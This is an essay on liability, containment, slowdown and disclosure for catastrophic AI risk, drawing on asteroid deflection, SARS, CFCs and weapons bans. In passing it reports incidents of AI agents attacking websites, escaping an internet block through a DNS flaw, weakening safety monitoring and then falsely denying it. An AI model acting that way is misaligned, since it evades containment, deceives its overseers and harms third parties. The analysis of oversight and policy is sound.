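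Companies have long been responsible for employees who disobey them. Nick Leeson, whom Giddens discusses as an example of life at the edge of technology, became the best-known "rogue trader" when his hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson went to prison. But Barings had let him both make trades and run the office that recorded them, and the British authorities later disqualified several of its directors from running companies. Calling Leeson a "rogue" was fair and did not excuse his managers. Calling an AI agent "rogue" is more likely to mislead people, because nobody can send the agent to prison, and if the blame stays with it, nobody is held accountable.

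Regulators can reject the excuse that an AI agent acted on its own. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* by the consultant Brinsa (2026).

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight. Companies are already legal persons, and people set them up partly because the owners usually don't have to pay the company's debts. If an AI agent were a legal person too, its developer might tell victims to sue the agent, which would have no assets to pay them with.

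Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring every such agent to carry insurance. The European Parliament raised that idea in 2017, along with a possible status of "electronic person", and more than 150 experts objected to the status in an open letter the next year. The Pope's argument is weaker against giving AI systems rights than against making them legally liable. If an AI system could suffer, a law might protect it from cruelty without making it liable for damage, as laws already do for animals.

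### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer. Most proposals start from either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its system causes no matter how careful it was. English landowners have been strictly liable since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) when something dangerous escapes from their land.

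Under the American judge Learned Hand's formula, a defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the chance of the accident it would have prevented and *L* the resulting loss. Disconnecting an agent from the internet is a small burden, so a court might well find OpenAI negligent over Medicare. Reasonable care is harder to define for a superintelligent system, because nobody yet has a reliable method for controlling one.

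The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the two rules also lead people to undertake different amounts of a dangerous activity. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, so it can ignore the remaining danger when it decides how many systems to build. Under strict liability, it has to consider that danger too. In terms of Jones's models, negligence gives a developer a reason to spend on safety (*x*), while strict liability also gives it a reason to use less AI (*T*).

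Under European Union rules due to apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people it injures can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. But the rules cover only products that a company has put on the market, so they probably would not have covered OpenAI's internal model.

Both rules fail for the largest harms. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that uncollectable catastrophe. In simplified form, the extra damages are *qH*/*n*, where *q* is the chance of the uncollectable harm, *H* is its cost and *n* is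 the chance of the smaller harm.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and a 1 in 50 chance of causing a lesser accident with the same origin. The extra damages for the lesser accident would be $50 billion, which the largest developers could pay. If the larger harm is extinction, the deaths of 340 million Americans alone would cost $3.4 quadrillion, at $10 million a life. Even if the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000, the extra damages come to $1.7 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth when it sold its shares in November. Many of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of extinction thousands of times higher.

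American courts would not award such sums under present law, because they rarely allow punitive damages of ten times the actual harm or more, and the actual harm in the Medicare case was close to nothing. Weil's proposal would therefore need new legislation, and even then it would suit a trillion-dollar disaster much better than an extinction.

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake checks their work before an accident. American nuclear plants operate under a similar scheme. Each carries its own policy, and all of them contribute if one has a serious accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. This provides money for victims, but an insurer has no financial reason to worry about extinction, since it would never have to pay the claim. A government could instead tax developers in advance for the risk they create. The tax wouldn't depend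 on anyone surviving to make a claim, but setting it would require an agreed estimate of the risk, which doesn't exist.

### The case for less blame

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and then reported it. If Australia prosecutes, other companies may decide to search less thoroughly. People who expect punishment also have a reason not to write down what investigators need to know to prevent the next accident.

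Covid showed how blame can damage cooperation between countries. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origin. The next month China put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially for unrelated reasons. China also never gave the World Health Organization's experts all the data they asked for. A government that expects to be blamed may hide evidence whether or not it is guilty, so the missing data does not show which account of the origin is right. Something similar could happen if an AI accident in one country affected a rival.

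There is some evidence that openness works better when it carries a smaller penalty. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and, where the hospital was at fault, accepting blame early and offering compensation. A study published in 2010 found that the rate of lawsuits fell by about two thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop.

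The OpenAI cases do not suggest that less blame would be enough by itself to get incidents disclosed. No regulator was threatening to punish the company for the Medicare breach in August, because none knew about it, and it still waited 29 days. A separate attack by its agents on a German wiki became public because Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be covered in research publications.

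A reporting deadline would deal with both problems if the penalty for missing it were much larger than the penalty for an honest accident. A company that found a breach in its records would then lose more by keeping quiet than by reporting it to Canberra.

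## Whether it can be stopped

Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, so for the worst harms prevention matters far more than liability. Stopping a danger can mean deflecting something that is already moving, containing something that has begun to spread, or declining to make it at all. NASA has practised deflection on an asteroid, health workers have contained epidemics, and governments have banned dangerous chemicals. Each approach has a counterpart in AI, but some suit AI much better than others.

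### Deflecting an asteroid

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Dimorphos posed no threat to Earth (Northern Arizona University, *New data from DART mission show a 33-minute change in asteroid orbit*), but astronomers could measure the effect of the crash by timing its orbit. According to Live Science, the spacecraft cost $314 million and NASA hoped to change the time each orbit took by at least 73 seconds. Cristina Thomas and colleagues found that each orbit, which had taken almost 12 hours, became 33 minutes shorter (*Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*, 2023). The spacecraft's own push would have shortened it by only about 7 minutes. The rest of the change came from rock that the crash threw off, which pushed the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust pushes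 a rocket.

Even so, the crash changed the asteroid's speed by only 2.7 millimetres a second. On a rough calculation, a change of that size would shift an asteroid's position along its path around the sun by about 2,600 kilometres in ten years, and by the radius of the Earth in about 25. A heavier spacecraft, or several, could shift it that far sooner. But deflection works best when astronomers find the asteroid decades ahead, because the effect of a small push grows over time.

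AI developers do something similar when they try to make models safer while continuing to build them. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that they need to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". NASA can steer an asteroid but cannot make it wait while engineers build a better spacecraft, whereas an AI company can postpone its next model.

### Containing an outbreak

SARS spread from southern China to 29 countries and territories in 2002 and 2003. It infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Doctors had no vaccine and no proven drug, but health workers isolated patients, traced their contacts and quarantined people who might be infected. In July 2003 the World Health Organization announced that they had broken every known chain of transmission.

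Whether containment works depends on *R*, the average number of people each patient infects. Early in the SARS outbreak *R* was about 3, so ten patients could lead to 30 new cases, then 90, then 270. To contain the outbreak, health workers had to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, or two thirds, so that each patient infected fewer than one other person on average. If *R* falls to 0.5, ten patients lead to only about ten more cases before the outbreak ends.

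SARS was easier to contain than Covid-19 because patients were most infectious when they were already very ill, and often in hospital. People with Covid could infect others before they felt sick. Containment also had to continue after the epidemic ended. In 2004 researchers caught SARS at a Beijing laboratory, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one.

Containing an AI system means preventing the theft of its weights and keeping its agents inside the computers where developers test them. Containment is possible, but it has already failed on a small scale. In September 2026, experimental OpenAI models got around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company suspended training for 11 days.

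If a dangerous model spread widely, health workers' methods for stopping outbreaks would be of limited use. A copied model has no symptoms, and anyone who has it can copy it again in minutes or store it for years. Preventing two thirds of the copying would not be enough if one remaining copy could do the damage. So containment has to work mostly before a model leaves the developer.

### How the world stopped making CFCs

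In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were popular partly because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

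Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed the damage, and the chemical industry asked for more research. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they endangered health, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers organised against further limits. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely.

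In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole. The next year DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but they would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. A limit on every producer would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont was well placed to supply it. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue.

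Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont told three American senators that a complete halt was not justified. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then tightened the treaty, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

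The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, or import products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

Every country has now ratified the protocol. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization cites the 2022 official assessment, which expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to their current policies. Meteorological Technology International reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, but the recovery dates show that the harm continues long after production stops.

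### Does AI meet the same conditions?

| Condition | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies made most of the supply | A few companies train the most capable models, and even fewer make the chips |
| Substitutes | Industry found them for most uses within about ten years | Specialised systems can replace general ones for some purposes |
| Verification | Scientists can measure CFCs in the air | Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is hard to tell what their chips are doing |
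| Military value | Very little | High, in cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons |

AI meets the first condition well, at least for now. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Governments that wanted to limit AI could begin with these suppliers and block chip sales to countries outside an agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. But China is building its own chip industry, partly in response to American export controls, so the threat of losing access to chips may weaken over time.

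A ban on training certain AI models would be harder to verify than the ban on the chemical CFC-11. From about 2012, somebody began making CFC-11 again. Scientists noticed that its concentration in the air was falling too slowly, and stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Training an AI model leaves no similar trace in the air. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers of a permitted one. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement falls by two thirds each year, it will be about one eightieth of its original level after four years, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites.

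The biggest difference is what each country could gain by cheating. The EPA estimated in the late 1980s that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over several generations. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country cut its CFCs. The United States therefore had good reason to act whatever others did. With AI, a government that stops alone gives up income and military strength and may remain in nearly as much danger, as the earlier illustration of five developers showed.

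DuPont's change of position is more encouraging. The company wanted rules that also bound its competitors, and its self-interest made the treaty easier to reach. AI companies that ask for such rules may have similar motives, but that would not make the rules useless. However, DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their money from advanced AI. They are therefore more likely to support limiting the speed of development than ending it.

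### Blinding lasers and germ weapons

Governments sometimes give up weapons that have military value. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company had already advertised a portable weapon, and the United States cancelled a laser programme that year. Armies have mostly kept to the ban. They gave up little by doing so, because they had other ways of disabling soldiers and could still use lasers to aim weapons.

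The ban on biological weapons failed in at least one very serious case. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention had no inspection system, and a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

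An AI treaty would need inspections for the same reason. A government could sign it, close the known commercial projects and move the work to a secret military site. That might be worse than the present situation, because companies at least publish some of what goes wrong. But a secret site big enough to train a leading model would need a lot of electricity and many thousands of chips, so it would be harder to hide than a fermenter.

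Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, points out that people have also held back from valuable civilian technologies, such as human cloning. Such cases attract less attention than inventions because there is no product to look at. They are evidence that people don't always build what is possible and useful, but few involved hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

### Slowing AI in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was asking for one, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

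Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to extend the agreement to authoritarian countries. Training would continue. He thought even one or two extra years before AI reached a critical level could greatly reduce the risk.

According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no incident prompted Anthropic to delay training for at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate the forecasters think is slightly too low. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its researchers can keep working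 during the delay.

Waiting periods might do more. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Lifland, keeping the 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These forecasts are uncertain, but the reason for the difference is plausible. A waiting period slows every round in which AI helps to improve AI, while Anthropic's delay affects one training run.

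OpenAI has gone further for short periods. It paused some training in the summer after the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It has since resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training when it is frightened enough, but also how quickly it starts again.

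In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

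The proposal is still a notable departure from the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control. But they have not committed the company to stop at any particular point, and it is hard to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap could be crude, but inspectors would only have to measure computing power, not settle an argument about safety.

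The American government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

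The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, would do almost the opposite. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, much as they could for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

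The definition needs work because it covers not only AI capable of disempowering humanity but also AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably include models that people already use. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has the support of several employees of leading AI companies but faces long odds in a Republican Congress. Those odds are evidence about the present Congress, but they do not show that a ban is impossible, any more than DuPont's opposition in early March 1988 showed that the world would keep making CFCs.

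### The case against a halt

Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The benefits of AI are a serious objection to delaying it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. In the extreme case where AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 62 million deaths, or about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. To save more lives than were lost, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths,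 that threshold falls to 0.075 points.

For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a year of useful safety work could easily justify a year's delay. For someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent, the delay would be justified only if AI's medical benefits were quite small. In the extreme case, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, so the many years of slowdown that Lifland recommends make sense only if the risk is high. The calculation counts only people alive now and treats every death equally. It also assumes that a halt would remove all of AI's medical benefits, although doctors could keep using existing models and developers could still build specialised ones.

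Another objection to a halt is that researchers learn about safety by studying capable models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple, and says using them to study advanced AI was like studying human psychology in bacteria. But he describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight, so researchers would have plenty to study during a halt. They would probably need stronger models eventually to test whether their methods still worked, but that is a better reason to limit a halt than to reject one.

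A badly designed halt could also make later progress more sudden. If companies stopped training large models but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could train a far more capable model as soon as the halt ended. Governments could reduce this danger by also limiting chips and research, then lifting the limits in stages. That would require much more intrusive rules, and a government might abuse its power to decide who may use large amounts of computing. Lifland accepts that governments would have to make contested judgements about which models to block, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to judge their own work.

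In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small. He agrees that developers' care matters for present systems, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts that such care will be enough for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, a slower race leads to the same outcome unless people use the time to find better methods or agree to stop.

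That leaves the fear that China would carry on. Lifland suggests pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The pause would use up some of their lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the negotiators would have little time. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

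Nobody knows whether China would accept a joint slowdown, because the United States has not offered one. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

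## What warning signs to expect

A government that refuses to slow AI today might change its mind after a clear enough warning. How clear the warning is depends partly on the kind of danger and on who sees the evidence first. Astronomers have the most experience with such warnings.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025 their estimate of the chance of impact passed 1 per cent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations' space office a formal warning about the asteroid. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) notes that the warning procedure had existed for more than ten years without being used.

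The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth kept rising for another three weeks. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) gives estimates of 1.2, 2.3 and 2.6 per cent, then 3.1 per cent on 18 February. The estimate fell to 1.5 per cent the next day, 0.28 per cent the day after and 0.005 per cent by 23 February. The peak was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European Space Agency's own calculation on the day of the peak was 2.8 per cent (ESA, 2025).

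When an asteroid is going to pass fairly close to Earth, the estimated chance of a collision normally rises and then collapses, though this can look like a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers about 1 per cent of the line. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance of a collision rises to 3.1 per cent. If they shorten it again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. ESA gave this explanation while the figure was still rising. Even at the peak, the chance that the asteroid would miss Earth was about 97 per cent.

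For a while the asteroid also had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, but NASA ruled out that impact using James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the asteroid is about 61 metres across and cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

People had good reason to trust these figures. Observing the asteroid did not change its course. Observatories around the world also send their measurements to a shared clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, and anyone with the skill can use them to calculate the orbit. Making new measurements is harder, and Scientific American reported in February 2025 that the asteroid was already too faint for most telescopes, though several large observatories were still following it.

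Astronomers can still miss an asteroid. In 2013 one about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people. Nobody had detected it, because it approached from the direction of the sun.

### Surviving for 200,000 years

People also take comfort from humanity's survival so far, which is sound reasoning for natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the yearly risk from all natural causes could be, given that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. Their method covers dangers that nobody has thought of, as well as asteroids and volcanoes.

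If the risk is constant, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*), where *μ* is the yearly rate of extinction. A high rate would make humanity's 200,000 years of survival very unlikely. For the chance of surviving that long to be one in a million, e^(−200,000*μ*) must equal 0.000001, so *μ* is 13.8 / 200,000, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider any higher rate almost impossible. If they instead rule out all rates that would have made survival less likely than one in ten, the limit is 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. Counting the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed lowers that limit to 1 in 870,000.

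Only survivors can make this calculation, which might bias it. Even if extinction were common, anyone who had escaped it would look back on a past without it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the survivors would then mostly be people who had developed science quickly, so their past would be short. In the simplest version of their model, correcting for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. This argument fails if science could not have arrived much sooner than it did, but they find that implausible because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

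The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the one-in-ten calculation rules out only a yearly risk above about 3 per cent. Counting AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives four years and a limit of about 44 per cent a year, and even that assumes the risk does not grow as models improve. Nobody has built superintelligent AI, so its *t* is zero. Since e^0 is 1, the record so far would be the same however dangerous such AI would be.

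There is some reason to think manufactured hazards are larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times the most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that such estimates are far more speculative than their own.

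The limits on natural extinction risk are also useful for dangers that are partly natural and partly human-made. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

### When the maker has the evidence

People have often been slow to act on early warnings about manufactured hazards. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

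Secrecy cannot explain that whole century, because the 1898 warning was public and came from a government factory inspector. The agency suggests another reason, which is that the costs of prevention usually come soon and fall on people who know they will have to pay, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, come later and fall less clearly on particular people.

The agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so its cases cannot show how often early warnings are right. In the agency's 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner tried to address this with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which examines cases where critics said governments had regulated a small or imaginary risk. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, reports that they found only four clear false alarms among 88 cases.

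An article from Cambridge Network, a business association, objects that the definition of false alarms made them hard to find. A case counted only if a government had acted and there was "high confidence" in the scientific evidence that the risk was low, a standard the critic considers subjective. The objection is fair, because the count doesn't show that the other 84 warnings were correct. It does show that proven false alarms are rarer than industry complaints suggest.

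In Exxon's case, researchers could compare a maker's private forecasts with what it told the public. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. They found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with later temperatures. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the test. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched independent scientists' forecasts. The company's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by 2000, give or take five years.

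In public, ExxonMobil stressed the uncertainties and disparaged climate models, though it denies misleading people. Two of the three researchers have given expert help to lawsuits against the company, but anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record.

Academic and government scientists knew as much about warming as Exxon did, so the public could learn from them that it was coming. People needed Exxon's memos only to learn that the company expected it too. The makers of leaded petrol had much more control over the evidence, because for decades they paid for nearly all the research. AI companies resemble them in that nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its permission, although anyone can test a model that is on sale.

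### How much silence is worth

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger exists, and astronomers look for it with a survey that misses 5 per cent of such dangers and never gives a false alarm. They find nothing. The chance that the danger exists and the survey missed it is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005, and the chance that there is no danger to find is 0.90. Given that the survey found nothing, the chance of danger is therefore 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.90), or about 0.6 per cent.

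Now suppose that the only source of information is the company that would cause the danger. If the danger exists, the company says nothing 70 per cent of the time, because it has not looked, has not understood what it found or prefers not to tell. If there is no danger, it says nothing 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm the other 5 per cent. If the company says nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10 per cent to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.855), or about 7.6 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration.

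| Source | Chance of silence if there is a danger | Chance of silence if there is none | Chance of danger after silence | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Maker | 70% | 95% | 7.6% | 40% |
| Maker with outside inspectors | 20% | 95% | 2.3% | 64% |

The maker's silence is almost no evidence of safety, but a warning from the maker raises the estimated chance of danger from 10 to 40 per cent, because a maker seldom speaks against its own product without a reason. If warnings help a company to raise money, as some critics of AI companies believe, they are weaker evidence. If the maker raised a false alarm 20 per cent of the time, its warning would raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent.

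Ten silences in a row from the maker would lower the chance to about 0.5 per cent if each were independent of the others. They probably wouldn't be, because a company with a reason to keep quiet in January is likely to have the same reason in June.

### The AI companies' record in 2026

AI companies have reported some warning signs themselves. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Four days later it described two more recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

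These admissions are more informative than silence, and OpenAI deserves some credit for making them. But the number 19 means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the company looked and what it chose to publish. If it publishes 40 cases next year, its agents may be behaving worse or its staff may be searching better. The number of known asteroids also rises when telescopes improve, but astronomers can correct for this because they know how much of the sky they have searched. Nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar correction. The delay also matters, because the public learned of cases from May after newer models had replaced the ones involved.

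Outside inspectors can help, as the last row of the table suggests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI that does AI research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too crude to reveal much about the risk.

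From August to October, METR had much greater access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They thought, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

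Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that they made METR's work harder to check but thought commercial sensitivity justified them.

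A detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could help rivals do the same, and so add to the danger it describes. People tracking asteroids hardly ever face this difficulty, because publishing an asteroid's orbit doesn't bring it any closer. The argument for withholding such details also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would really have helped a competitor.

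Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company, so that legislators could read the evidence without passing it to other developers. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Good described in which AI designs better AI. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress has not sped up apart from one jump, though Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at publicly released models could argue this.

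Anthropic's reports show how much can depend on wording. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above 2 was plausible. Both versions fit the same data, but the public one would have reassured readers more.

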